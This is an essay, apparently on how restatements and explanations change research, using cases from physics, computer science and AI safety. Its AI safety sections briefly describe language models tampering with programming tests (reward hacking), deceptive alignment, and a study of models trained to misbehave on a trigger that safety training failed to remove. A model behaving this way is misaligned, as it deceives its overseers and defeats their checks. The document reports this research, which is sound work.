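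Writers of public explanations may get little credit even when the explanations work. If Thompson and Hanley's estimate is right, a student who wrote one of the chemistry articles influenced hundreds of papers, but hardly any of those papers would have cited it. Many scientists even think that public work harms the people who do it.

This belief is usually called the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who became famous through his books and television programmes. It combines the claim that popularisers are weaker scientists with the claim that their colleagues punish them for popularising. Sagan's career contradicts the first claim but supports the second. He published about one peer-reviewed paper a month for almost 40 years, yet Harvard refused him tenure and the US National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination. His biographers attribute both decisions to his public reputation.

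*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) tested both claims on researchers at CNRS, the French national research organisation. It used annual reports from 2004 to 2006, in which researchers listed activities such as school visits, public lectures and press interviews. Of the 3,659 scientists whose reports could be matched to reliable publication records, about 41% had done at least one such activity in the three years.

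The popularisers had slightly better records. They published an average of 2.38 papers a year, compared with 2.28 for the whole group. They also had a higher h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each) for the length of their careers. In the life sciences, for example, popularisers gained 0.81 points a year and others 0.75. The quarter of scientists with the weakest records were no more likely than the rest to popularise.

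This disproves the claim that popularisers at CNRS were worse scientists, at least by these measures, but it does not show that popularising made them better. People sometimes cite it as if it did. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* (2014), for example, says the finding supports the idea that outreach benefits researchers too. Jensen and colleagues considered that explanation but doubted it was the main one.

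Jensen and colleagues found more support for the idea that journalists seek out prominent scientists. Researchers who appeared in the press had gained 0.82 h-index points a year, compared with 0.70 for those who did not. Researchers who helped with open days, which are more often their own initiative, had slightly lower scores than the rest, though the difference was not significant. Seniority also matters, since the h-index no longer predicted who popularised when they compared scientists of the same rank, age and discipline. Some people may also be more active in everything, since more scientists combined popularisation, teaching and work with industry than would be expected by chance.

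### Promotions

To test the second claim, Jensen and colleagues examined 586 candidates for promotion to senior positions, 179 of whom succeeded. Among candidates with similar publication records, popularisers had about 1.5 times the odds of promotion. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall and was significant only in the life sciences. For the next promotion up, popularisers had slightly lower odds, but that difference was not significant either.

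This comparison could miss some kinds of harm. It adjusts for publication records, so if popularising took time away from research and left someone with fewer papers, the adjustment would hide that harm. CNRS researchers also mostly have permanent jobs, while Sagan had difficulty getting one at Harvard. The study provides little evidence about young researchers on short contracts, who have the most to lose.

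Later evidence about that group is mostly opinion. US biologists and physicists interviewed for *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* (2012) thought outreach brought them little professional reward, especially in tenure decisions. *Science that speaks* (2025) mentions reports of junior researchers being discouraged from writing popular articles. These accounts show that scientists believe outreach is penalized or unrewarded, but widespread beliefs can be wrong, as structural biologists' fear of being scooped was.

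In *A statistical picture of popularization activities and their evolutions in France* (2011), Jensen followed 7,086 CNRS scientists for six years. About 42% never took part in popularisation, 8% took part every year, and the most active 5% did half of all the work. The form for promotion to senior positions allowed nine lines for 20 years of outreach. Jensen concluded that CNRS officially treated popularisation as a duty but in practice expected researchers to do it for fun, outside working hours.

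Yet the number of activities rose by about 60% over the six years without any obvious improvement in rewards. Jensen attributes most of the rise to public demand for subjects such as the brain and nanotechnology. He also thinks the World Year of Physics in 2005 had a lasting effect, because the share of physicists who popularised rose from 26% to 34% that year and did not fall back to its old level. But the share among social scientists also rose by eight points that year, so the event may not have caused the increase.

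Better career rewards might not change much. In a questionnaire study that Jensen and colleagues discuss, academics who did not intend to take part in outreach tended to dislike the idea, doubt their skills or think their colleagues did not do it. Lack of career recognition was not an important factor. If the same is true of distillation, then training and visible examples might produce more of it than a change in promotion rules would. But distillation may differ from outreach, because writing a careful synthesis takes far more time than giving a school talk.

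### Access, attention and clarity

None of these studies compared a clear explanation with an unclear one. Thompson and Hanley compared having an article with having none, and the studies of newspapers and tweets measured what happens when more people hear about a paper. Access can matter even if the explanation stays the same. Thompson and Hanley cite a study by Biasi and Moser of German textbooks during the Second World War. When the books became more accessible to American researchers, the number of new articles, books, patents and PhDs in those subjects increased.

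To test the effect of clarity, researchers could write two versions of each article with the same facts and references, one well explained and one not, and publish one of them at random. They would also need a better outcome measure than shared wording, because an article that spread a mistake through a hundred papers would score as well on cosine similarity as one that spread a useful idea. Experts could instead compare the later papers for errors or for the quality of their research questions, without knowing which version was published.

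Fields without settled methods would be harder to study. Thompson and Hanley could find missing topics by checking syllabuses, because chemists broadly agree on what a graduate student should learn. Where schools of thought disagree about that, choosing the topics means taking a side, and a single encyclopedia article may draw readers towards one school's vocabulary. Such fields are also often small, so their articles may get closer to the 100 monthly views seen in econometrics than the 4,400 in chemistry. With so few readers, an experiment might need hundreds of articles to detect an effect, and a young field may not have that many topics to explain.

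## Cases where a restated problem changed what researchers did

Most reviews and encyclopedia articles describe a problem in the terms researchers already use. A restatement changes the terms, and people who want more distillation often point to famous restatements as proof of its value. As with reviews, citation counts alone cannot show whether one of them changed later research. It is better to ask five questions about each case:

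1. What were researchers doing before?
2. What did the restatement add?
3. What did they do afterwards?
4. How much of it was a new result?
5. Would the change have come anyway?

The fourth question matters because a paper that restates a problem may also contain a new theorem, and the theorem might deserve the credit. The fifth is the hardest, but a rough comparison is possible when two people had the same idea independently, or when a restatement reached some places and not others.

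### Dyson and quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how light interacts with electrons and other charged particles. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and each extra photon multiplies the effect by about 1/137. Exchanging two photons should therefore matter less than 1% as much as exchanging one, and exchanging three less than a ten-thousandth as much. Physicists in the 1930s hoped to calculate the first few contributions and ignore the rest. The first worked well, but the next ones came out infinite.

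The algebra was also unwieldy. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser mentions a student of Werner Heisenberg who attempted just the first round of corrections in the mid-1930s and soon had hundreds of terms to track.

By 1948 physicists had two ways to remove the infinities, at least in simple cases. Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had independently developed similar algebraic methods. Richard Feynman drew particles meeting and parting, and wrote a mathematical expression for each drawing. He presented the drawings that spring to a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania, late in the day, after a very long lecture by Schwinger. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting him, and others asked in exasperation what rules the drawings followed. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and an expert on the theory, needed repeated coaching.

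Freeman Dyson was then a graduate student at Cornell. He discussed the diagrams with Feynman all spring, drove across the country with him, and then attended a summer school where Schwinger lectured. By September, according to Kaiser, he was the only person who had spent long hours with both men. His first paper, which reached the journal in October, proved that the rival methods were equivalent. *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics*, the follow-up, gives detailed rules for calculating to any desired accuracy and a consistent way to remove the infinities, according to its abstract. Both papers appeared months before Feynman's own.

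Dyson's rules turned each drawing into a formula. In Kaiser's simplified notation, *B*(*x*,*y*) stands for an electron travelling undisturbed from *x* to *y*, *C*(*x*,*y*) for a photon doing the same, and *eD* for each point where an electron and a photon meet. Suppose an electron emits a photon at point 1, gets deflected by a magnetic field at point 0, and reabsorbs its photon at point 2. The drawing has three meeting points, two electron lines and one photon line, so its contribution is

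*e*³ ∫ *D* *B*(1,0) *D* *B*(0,2) *D* *C*(1,2)

where the integral adds up all the places and times at which the photon could leave and return. To get the full answer, a physicist draws every distinct diagram up to some number of meeting points and adds the contributions. A student could follow this recipe without being able to derive it.

### How the diagrams spread

Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that autumn, where he shared an office with 11 other young theorists and taught them the method. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used it to calculate the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001147 in suitable units, which agreed very well with experiments. Other physicists later found algebraic errors that changed the fifth decimal place. Kaiser comments that before the war nobody had dreamed such a calculation was possible.

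The members of this group then took teaching jobs around the United States. Kaiser examined every *Physical Review* article from 1949 to 1954 that used the diagrams. The Princeton postdocs, or students and colleagues they had trained, submitted more than four-fifths of them. Nearly all of the 114 authors had learned from Dyson, from someone he had taught, or from Feynman himself.

Departments without such a person did not adopt the diagrams, even years after Dyson published his instructions. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the Princeton group, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody nearby could teach him. Soviet physicists made little use of the diagrams until they could meet Americans again in the mid-1950s. A few learned from print alone, but they mastered only one way of calculating and missed the more improvised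 uses.

So Dyson's success is only partly a success for clear writing. His papers made the method teachable, but most physicists still needed a teacher.

How much of Dyson's work was new is also debatable. Dyson was too modest when he said he had used "no new ideas or techniques" (quoted in Wüthrich's 2013 book *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*). Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman had dealt only with the first round of corrections in a few specific problems, while Dyson argued that the infinities could be removed at every level of correction. Wüthrich also thinks Feynman's colleagues had a better reason to be sceptical than the missing rules. Feynman had built his method on an older picture in which a wave describes where a particle is likely to be, but by the 1940s theorists treated particles as disturbances of a field. Dyson translated the diagrams into this newer theory, so he reworked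 the idea before he explained it, as Olah and Carter say good distillers must.

Physicists used the diagrams mostly for purposes Dyson had not justified. Fewer than 20% of the *Physical Review* articles applied them to calculations in quantum electrodynamics, and over half were about nuclear particles. For those particles, the number corresponding to 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57, so each more complicated diagram mattered more than the last and the sum was useless. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any such calculation. Theorists kept drawing the diagrams to picture or classify collisions, but they found a sound method of calculating nuclear forces only after a discovery in 1973.

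Some of this change would surely have come without Dyson. Feynman published his papers in 1949, and someone would probably have noticed the equivalence within a few years. But Feynman had tried to explain the diagrams in person to some of the best physicists in the world and had mostly failed, so Dyson probably saved the field several years. Dyson received plenty of credit in citations, with his two papers cited more often than Feynman's even years later, but the 1965 Nobel Prize for the theory went to Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman.

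### Karp's 21 problems

Computer scientists in the 1960s spent much of their time on problems with a huge number of possible answers, such as finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, known as the travelling salesman problem. They worked on these problems separately. Richard Karp had studied the travelling salesman problem, circuit design and assembly-line balancing.

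Jack Edmonds and others had distinguished efficient methods, whose running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, from methods whose running time grows exponentially. With 60 items, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion. For many problems, researchers had found only exponential methods and did not know whether to keep looking for efficient ones.

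In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that an efficient method for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true, would give an efficient method for every problem in the class now called NP. This class contains the yes-or-no problems for which a correct "yes" is easy to check given a solution.

His proof relied on reduction, which means translating one problem into another so that the answer to the second also answers the first. Suppose somebody wants to know whether the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 can form two groups with equal totals. They add up to 26, so each group would have to total 13. If each number is divided by 13 and the result is treated as the size of a parcel, the question becomes whether the five parcels fit into two bins that each hold 1 unit. The parcels take up exactly 2 units, so they fit only if both bins are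 full, which happens only if the two groups of numbers have equal totals. Here they do, since 5 + 8 = 13 and 3 + 4 + 6 = 13.

Because the translation takes almost no time, any fast method for packing parcels also gives a fast method for splitting numbers. So if splitting numbers has no fast method, neither does packing parcels.

Karp read Cook's paper and saw that many familiar problems were likely to be as general as satisfiability. In 1972 he presented a list of 21 problems, including satisfiability itself, and linked them all by reductions. An efficient method for any one of them would yield efficient methods for the other 20 and for everything else in NP. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, counts 19 of them as additions to Cook's results.

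*Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* contained new results, but most were modest. In his introduction to a reprint, Karp (2010) recalls that most of the reductions were "easy to find", and that other people supplied one he could not. Cook had proved the deep theorem, and Karp's contribution was mainly to choose problems that many people cared about. The blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2005) credits Cook with making the question interesting to logicians and Karp with making it important to everyone else.

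### What computer scientists did next

Johnson was a graduate student at the time. Albert Meyer suggested parcel packing to him as a thesis topic, saying, "You don't need to know anything – you just have to be clever." Over lunch at the 1972 conference, Johnson told Karp he had proved that this problem belonged on the list too, then felt embarrassed that the proof was so simple. Anyone could now take a stubborn problem from their own work and try to reduce a problem on the list to it. Success gave them a publishable result and a good reason to stop looking for an exact, efficient method.

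Johnson and Michael Garey collected about 300 such problems in a book they finished in 1979. They had promised their publisher sales of 5,000 copies and sold more than 50,000. Karp later wrote, in *P Versus NP*, that researchers had used the technique on thousands of problems from mathematics, science, engineering and business.

Researchers also put more effort into approximate answers, and reductions helped them find problems where even a rough answer is as hard to find as the best one. In an example based on a 1974 result of Sahni and Gonzalez, roads join some pairs of ten towns, and the problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit each town once using only the roads. This becomes a traveling salesman problem if the distance between two towns is 1 when a road joins them and 30 when none does. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length 10. Otherwise every tour includes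 at least one step between towns with no road, so its length is at least 9 + 30 = 39. A method that always found a tour no more than three times the shortest would return 30 or less in the first case and 39 or more in the second, so it would also solve the original problem.

None of this required a proof that the problems are hard. At the 1972 conference, John Hopcroft predicted that nobody would prove within five years that any of them needed more than quadratic time. Forty years later, Johnson reported that there was still no such proof.

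Cook's idea would have appeared without him, because Leonid Levin had it in Moscow at about the same time, along with his own list of six problems. Levin's paper came out in 1973, was two pages long and left out all the proofs. People who heard him speak were excited, and one called his work a turning point. But according to Johnson, his influence did not spread much further, and Soviet theorists took up the subject mainly through the papers of Cook and Karp.

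Karp's presentation may not explain the difference by itself, because Levin also had political trouble, and the Soviet authorities refused him his doctorate. In the West, others were already extending Cook's work when Karp presented his list, so a longer list would probably have appeared within a year or two without him, though whoever wrote it might have chosen less familiar problems. Cook won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, in 1982, and Karp won it in 1985, though he had done much else by then.

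### Von Neumann, Hermann and Bell

Physicists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether quantum mechanics is complete. The theory usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. It would be incomplete if particles had further properties, known as hidden variables, that fixed each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many people took as proof that hidden variables were impossible.

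In quantum mechanics, the average value of a sum of quantities always equals the sum of their separate averages, even when nobody can measure the quantities at the same time. As one step in his argument, von Neumann applied this rule to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. He concluded that no such states exist.

John Bell used an example that shows why this is a strong demand. An electron's spin along one direction always comes out as +1 or −1, in suitable units, and so does its spin along a second direction at right angles. Physicists measure the sum of the two separately, with a different setting of the apparatus, and it always comes out as about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables fixed all three values, the rule would require two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to 1.41 or −1.41, which is impossible because they can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. But experiments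 show only that the rule holds for averages over many electrons, so it need not hold for each electron.

The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann objected to this step in a 1933 essay and a 1935 treatise. The usual story is that physicists ignored her. *Grete Hermann* (2008), for example, reports that they almost completely overlooked her refutation for nearly 30 years, until Bell found the flaw again.

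Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, shows that Bohr, Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker did read Hermann's 1933 essay and took it very seriously. Von Weizsäcker wrote back conceding that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, but he thought there were good physical reasons against them. Hermann was surprised that he conceded this so easily. After long discussions with Heisenberg, she came to agree with him about the physics.

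This helps explain why her publications had so little effect. The treatise appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read. Her four-page summary in a well-known science journal did not mention von Neumann. She also argued that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables, because quantum mechanics already identified the causes of each result after the event, so physicists who agreed with her had no reason to change their work.

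### Whether von Neumann made a mistake

Scholars still disagree about what Hermann and Bell had found. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, agree with them that von Neumann overlooked an obvious possibility, that the rule about sums could fail for the hidden states and still hold for the observed averages. They do not think Bell went too far when he called the argument silly.

Dieks, following Jeffrey Bub, replies that for von Neumann the rule was a definition, so it cannot be false. Nobody can measure two incompatible quantities together and add the results, so von Neumann defined their sum as the quantity whose average equals the sum of the averages. On this reading, his real assumption was that every physical quantity corresponds to an operator, the kind of mathematical object that quantum mechanics uses. He concluded only that a theory with hidden variables would have to give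 up this correspondence, which is true.

Mermin and Schack answer that von Neumann's other assumptions supply a second definition of a sum, as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two operators. Under this definition, the rule about averages is a claim that could be false. The dispute therefore depends largely on which definition von Neumann was using.

Other writers fall in between. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) calls the result correct and interesting but argues that von Neumann read too much into it. Golub and Lamoreaux, in *Hidden Variables* (2024), believe he was exploring the consequences of hidden variables and never offered a proof that they were impossible. They point out that he promises to "prove" something in the English edition, but the German verb, *prüfen*, means to examine or test. The translation may have misled English readers, but Golub and Lamoreaux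 acknowledge that Hermann probably read the original.

If Dieks is right, one of the best-known clarifications in physics rests partly on a misreading. Bell's later work does not depend on whether Dieks is right. A clarification can evidently be useful to a field even if it is unfair to the person it corrects.

### What Bell added

In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics. This convinced Bell that something was wrong with von Neumann's argument. He criticised it in a paper that appeared in 1966, but his 1964 paper had far more influence. In it he derived an inequality that a large class of hidden-variable theories must satisfy and that quantum mechanics violates.

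The version most experimenters use dates from 1969. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories, where experimenters choose between two settings of their equipment. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry hidden instructions that fix the results in advance, *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the two settings in one laboratory and *B*₁ and *B*₂ for those in the other, and that the choice of setting in one laboratory cannot affect the result in the other. Then consider

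*A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₁ − *A*₂*B*₂ = *A*₁(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *A*₂(*B*₁ − *B*₂)

If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs of particles must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experimenters can estimate each of the four terms from separate pairs and check whether the resulting average exceeds 2.

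John Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test in 1972, and Alain Aspect's group ran better ones in the early 1980s. The results agreed with quantum mechanics. In 2015 several groups closed the main remaining loopholes, and in 2022 Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included such experiments. Theories like Bohm's survive because they allow distant particles to influence each other.

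Hermann and Bell made closely related criticisms about thirty years apart, and theirs is the closest to a controlled comparison among these cases. Hermann's clarification, made in 1935, changed very little. Obscure publication cannot fully explain why Bell's work had more effect, since his 1964 paper appeared in a new journal that soon closed. The comparison is still far from clean, because Bell wrote after Bohm had shown that hidden variables were possible, and when experiments on pairs of photons were becoming practical. Bell's inequality was also a new theorem, so the pair is better evidence for the value of a test than for the value of clarification.

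### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

AI alignment has had several influential restatements of its own. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Much of the earlier writing about dangerous AI concerned hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, and many machine learning researchers found it too speculative to work on. *Concrete Problems* described the risks as accidents that could happen to an ordinary learning system, such as a cleaning robot. It listed five problems:

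- the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects);
- it hides a mess instead of cleaning it, because its score depends on the mess it can see (reward hacking);
- people cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight);
- it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration);
- it learns in an office and then behaves badly in a factory (distributional shift).

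"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reviewed earlier work on a list of problems and suggested experiments to try, but contained no new theorem or experiment. A year later, DeepMind researchers published eight tiny grid games for testing the safety of learning systems, and four of them closely matched problems on the list. In 2019, OpenAI released a set of simulated robot tasks for safe exploration, one of the listed problems.

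Some of this work would have happened anyway. Researchers had studied safe exploration and distributional shift for years under those names. The authors also worked at or near the laboratories that did much of the follow-up work, and Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote a leading 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, so the authors may have been describing work they already planned to do. Still, the list gave students and newcomers a way to work on safety with ordinary machine learning methods.

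As of 2026, none of the five problems is solved, but some have become more pressing than others. Reward hacking is now a common problem for developers of language models, which sometimes pass a programming test by tampering with it. Scalable oversight has become more urgent as models take on tasks that people struggle to check. Harmful side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase, get less attention.

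### Learned optimisation and wrong goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, is a purer example of clarification. People who worried about AI had already discussed the possibility that training a system for one goal might produce a system with another. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Hubinger and his colleagues named the parts of this worry. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the training goal. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will protect its real goal.

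The terms caught on quickly among alignment researchers. But the paper included no experiment, and it was hard to see how to run one, because nobody could look inside a network to find out whether it was searching for anything.

Experiments followed when other researchers judged systems by their behaviour and no longer needed to know whether there was a mesa-optimizer inside. In a 2022 conference paper, Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing program on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. They called this goal misgeneralization. Researchers at DeepMind published more examples the same year, including a program that had learned to follow a helpful guide and kept following when the guide led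 it wrong.

The 2019 paper needed a second restatement before it led to experiments of this kind. A sceptic could also say that the experiments showed something familiar, since machine learning researchers knew long before 2019 that systems learn cues that happen to work in training. But the new vocabulary did draw attention to the dangerous cases, in which the system stays competent.

Later experiments studied deception. In a 2024 study led by Hubinger, researchers trained language models to misbehave when given a trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. As of 2026, developers test new models for signs of deception, but no test can yet establish that a well-behaved model has the goals its developers intended. Researchers also haven't settled whether today's models contain mesa-optimizers in the original sense.

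### Toy models of superposition

The clearest case of an old idea becoming a research programme comes from interpretability. Researchers wanted to understand a network by finding out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had seen such neurons in modern networks by 2016, and by 2018 Olah was stressing how serious an obstacle they were. One proposed explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Sharkey traces this idea to about 2016 in interpretability and perhaps to 1997 in neuroscience. For several years, researchers made little visible progress.

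In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then recover them. They could see everything that happened because they had chosen the features themselves.

In one arrangement, two neurons store five features. Two neurons can only represent points on a flat surface, so the network gives each feature a direction on it, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a star. When one feature is fully on, readings along the two neighbouring directions show a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and readings along the other two are negative. The network can remove all the false signals by subtracting a little more than 0.31 from every reading and setting anything below zero to zero.

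A network that stores five features in two neurons makes mistakes when several features are on at once. If each feature is on only 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about one case in a thousand, so the network can store three extra features and rarely make a mistake. When features are on most of the time, the mistakes outweigh the benefit of the extra features, and the small networks stored only as many features as they had neurons.

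The paper turned a vague suggestion into something people could produce, measure and vary. It also indicated that researchers should look in large networks for a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse dictionary learning, a method for finding such lists, had existed since the 1990s. Within about a year of the paper, several groups had applied it to language models and found many directions that seemed to have a single meaning.

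The timing fits the claim that *Toy Models* caused this, and Sharkey, who worked on one of the early applications, credits the paper. But another group had already used dictionary learning on a language model in 2021, so somebody might well have done the same work without *Toy Models*.

The programme then ran into problems. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they choose. A smaller dictionary misses some features entirely. Researchers got mixed results when they tried to use the features for practical tasks. After one such study in 2025, Sharkey saw a crisis, though he noted that good work with these methods continued. He favours a rival approach, developed partly by his own team, that divides up a network's weights instead of its activity, so he is not a neutral judge. He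 accepted that this approach was not yet robust enough to be proven on large networks.

In 2026 superposition is still a standard explanation for why one neuron can have several meanings, and researchers still use dictionary methods alongside others. Most doubts are about whether the "features" these methods find are the network's real working parts. The toy models did not settle that question, because the researchers who built them had supplied the features.

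### Tools, tests and lists of tasks

Side by side, the cases differ most in what a reader could do after finishing the paper.

| Restatement | What readers could do next | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann, 1935 | very little | a criticism of one step in an argument |
| Dyson, 1949 | calculate by fixed rules | removal of the infinities at every level |
| Bell, 1964 | run an experiment | the inequality |
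| Karp, 1972 | add more problems to the list | the reductions |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | choose a problem and a suggested experiment | no result |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization*, 2019 | argue more precisely | concepts, but no result |
| *Toy Models*, 2022 | vary a small model; search for features in large ones | experiments on small networks |

The restatements that quickly changed what people did each supplied a tool, a test or a list of tasks. Hermann's supplied none of these. The restatement about learned optimisation led to tests for wrong goals after other people had redefined the problem in terms of behaviour. Thurston's geometrization programme also fits the pattern, because it gave other mathematicians theorems to prove.

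This suggests that clarity is rarely enough, but we can't separate the effect of clarity from that of new results in these seven cases, because most of the effective papers contained both. *Concrete Problems* is the only paper that had a quick effect without a new result, and its authors were unusually well placed to follow their own advice.

A restatement's success may depend as much on the people who spread it as on its content. Dyson had an office full of postdocs, and Garey and Johnson's textbook brought Karp's method to a wide audience. Hermann had no comparable group of physicists to carry on her work. Teaching a restatement may therefore deserve as much effort as writing it.

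A change in what researchers do is also not always an improvement. Theorists drew Feynman diagrams of nuclear forces for two decades without a sound way to calculate with them, and dictionary learning may turn out to have been a detour. An easy-to-use tool attracts people whether or not it suits their problem. Like a misleading synthesis, an unsuitable tool may stay in use longer in a field without settled methods.

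### The restatements nobody remembers

All these cases are famous, which seriously weakens any conclusion drawn from them. Researchers have presumably published thousands of restatements that changed nothing, and historians have no reason to write about most of them. Even Hermann is known today largely because Bell later made a similar point and succeeded. The historian Max Jammer drew attention to her treatise in 1974, after Bell's criticism had made it interesting.

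An invented example shows how studying only the successes can mislead. Suppose 1,000 papers restate a problem, and 100 of them also supply a tool. Five of those 100 change their field, as does one of the other 900. Supplying a tool raises the chance of success from about 0.1% to 5%, but 95% of the papers with a tool still fail. Someone who studied only the six successes could not learn either rate, and might conclude that a tool almost guarantees success because five of the six supplied one.

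Anyone deciding whether to fund restatements most needs to know how often they fail, which these histories do not show. Funding 20 restatements would be worthwhile if one of them changed its field as much as Karp's did, but if it took 2,000 to get one like that, the money might do more good elsewhere.

To study how often restatements change later work, researchers could collect every restatement published in one year at a conference that asks for conceptual work, such as Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. People who did not know what happened next could record whether each one supplied a tool, a test or a list of tasks, and how much of it was a new result. Others could then check ten years of later papers for changes in method as well as citations. They would still have to judge what would have happened anyway, but they would be counting the restatements that changed nothing as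 well as those that succeeded.

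## Whether explanation or results give a field shared methods

The restatements that quickly changed what researchers did each came with a tool, a test or a list of tasks. Alignment researchers disagree about what this means for a field with competing schools. Some think the schools will develop shared methods by explaining their ways of thinking to one another. Others think only impressive results can produce shared methods. If so, a young field may be right to reward results first.

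### Wentworth and Kwa

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency (what it means for a system to pursue goals), takes the first view in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He quotes Kuhn's remark that writers on optics before Newton had to build their field from its foundations, and thinks it applies to alignment. Researchers have to spend a lot of effort explaining their "frames, tools, agenda, and strategy" because readers do not share them. A frame is roughly a way of looking at a problem, including the concepts a person uses and the questions they think worth asking. Wentworth considers explaining these things a necessary step towards a paradigm.

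Thomas Kwa thinks this advice is misguided. On his reading of Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people in rival schools already consider important, not by researchers exchanging frames until everyone agrees on some average of them. He therefore advises people to find out which problems others care about, then use their own methods to solve them. In alignment, he suggests looking for problems that matter to each of five clusters of researchers, from theorists such as Nate Soares to interpretability researchers such as David Bau.

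Kwa's advice also depends on explanation, because somebody has to describe what each school is trying to solve. A good description would save other researchers from having to ask. But it would explain other people's problems, whereas Wentworth mainly wants researchers to explain their own frames.

Wentworth could answer that the problems everyone recognises may be the wrong ones. In *The Plan*, he says that people who think about alignment are fundamentally confused, meaning that they lack the right frames and so do not know which questions matter most. If he is right, a problem that all five clusters care about might just be the easiest one to notice.

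### What Kuhn wrote about winning schools

Kwa relies on Kuhn's statement that paradigms gain their status by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that practitioners regard as acute. The history of electricity mostly supports this, since one school won rather than merging with the others on equal terms. Several experimenters who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two people independently invented the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Franklin set out to explain the jar, and his success was the best argument for his theory, even though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

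The history of optics is evidence against relying on explanation alone. Newton drew on concepts, observations and techniques from the books of all the rival schools, but the schools did not unite until he had produced his own theory.

However, the electricians' case does not quite match Kwa's recommendation to begin with a problem that every school considers acute. One school created the problem by following its own theory until it led to a strange new device.

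Franklin's explanation also depended on an earlier change in what physicists accepted as an explanation. Many in the seventeenth century wanted to know how one body pushed another, and thought that an attraction built into matter explained nothing. Newton's theory of gravity worked so well that physicists gradually gave up this demand. By the 1740s, electricians could speak of an attractive power in the electric fluid without being ridiculed. According to Kuhn, this let them see that a charged body can act on another at a distance, which was the key to Franklin's account of the Leyden jar.

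Kuhn also thinks that solving the acute problems is rarely enough to win scientists over to a new paradigm. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's when he proposed it. A new paradigm is at first "largely a promise of success", and its earliest supporters adopt it partly on faith, or because it seems neater than the old one. If scientists judged new theories only by the problems they had already solved, there would be very few major revolutions. Kuhn is mostly describing revolutions in mature sciences, where everyone has trained in the same older paradigm and knows where it fails. Preparadigmatic schools lack this common starting point, so they should find it even harder to agree on what counts as a success.

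### Recognising a success

Perhaps rival schools can recognise a success only once they understand it and agree on what counts as success. If so, a field needs both explanation and results, and some explanation has to come first.

The wave theory of light fits this view well. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the theory, showed that it predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which he considered absurd. When Augustin Fresnel demonstrated that the spot exists, French resistance to the theory collapsed. But Poisson first had to understand the theory well enough to derive the prediction, and both sides had to agree on what a bright spot would mean. Kuhn calls such cases extremely rare. Bell's inequality later gave physicists a similar test for many hidden-variable theories, and Karp's reductions were successes that any computer scientist could check.

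In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn suggests that people can join a school before they understand its theory. A school can usually describe a few of its results in words that its rivals understand, even if they cannot follow the theory. Newcomers may conclude that the school is doing something right and join it to find out what. Established researchers rarely change their minds this way until late in a dispute, and generally need what Kuhn calls translation. People on both sides look for the words that cause misunderstanding between the groups but not within either group. They then use everyday language to work out what the other side would see and say in particular situations, and try not to dismiss its statements as error or madness. In time, each side can predict what the other will say.

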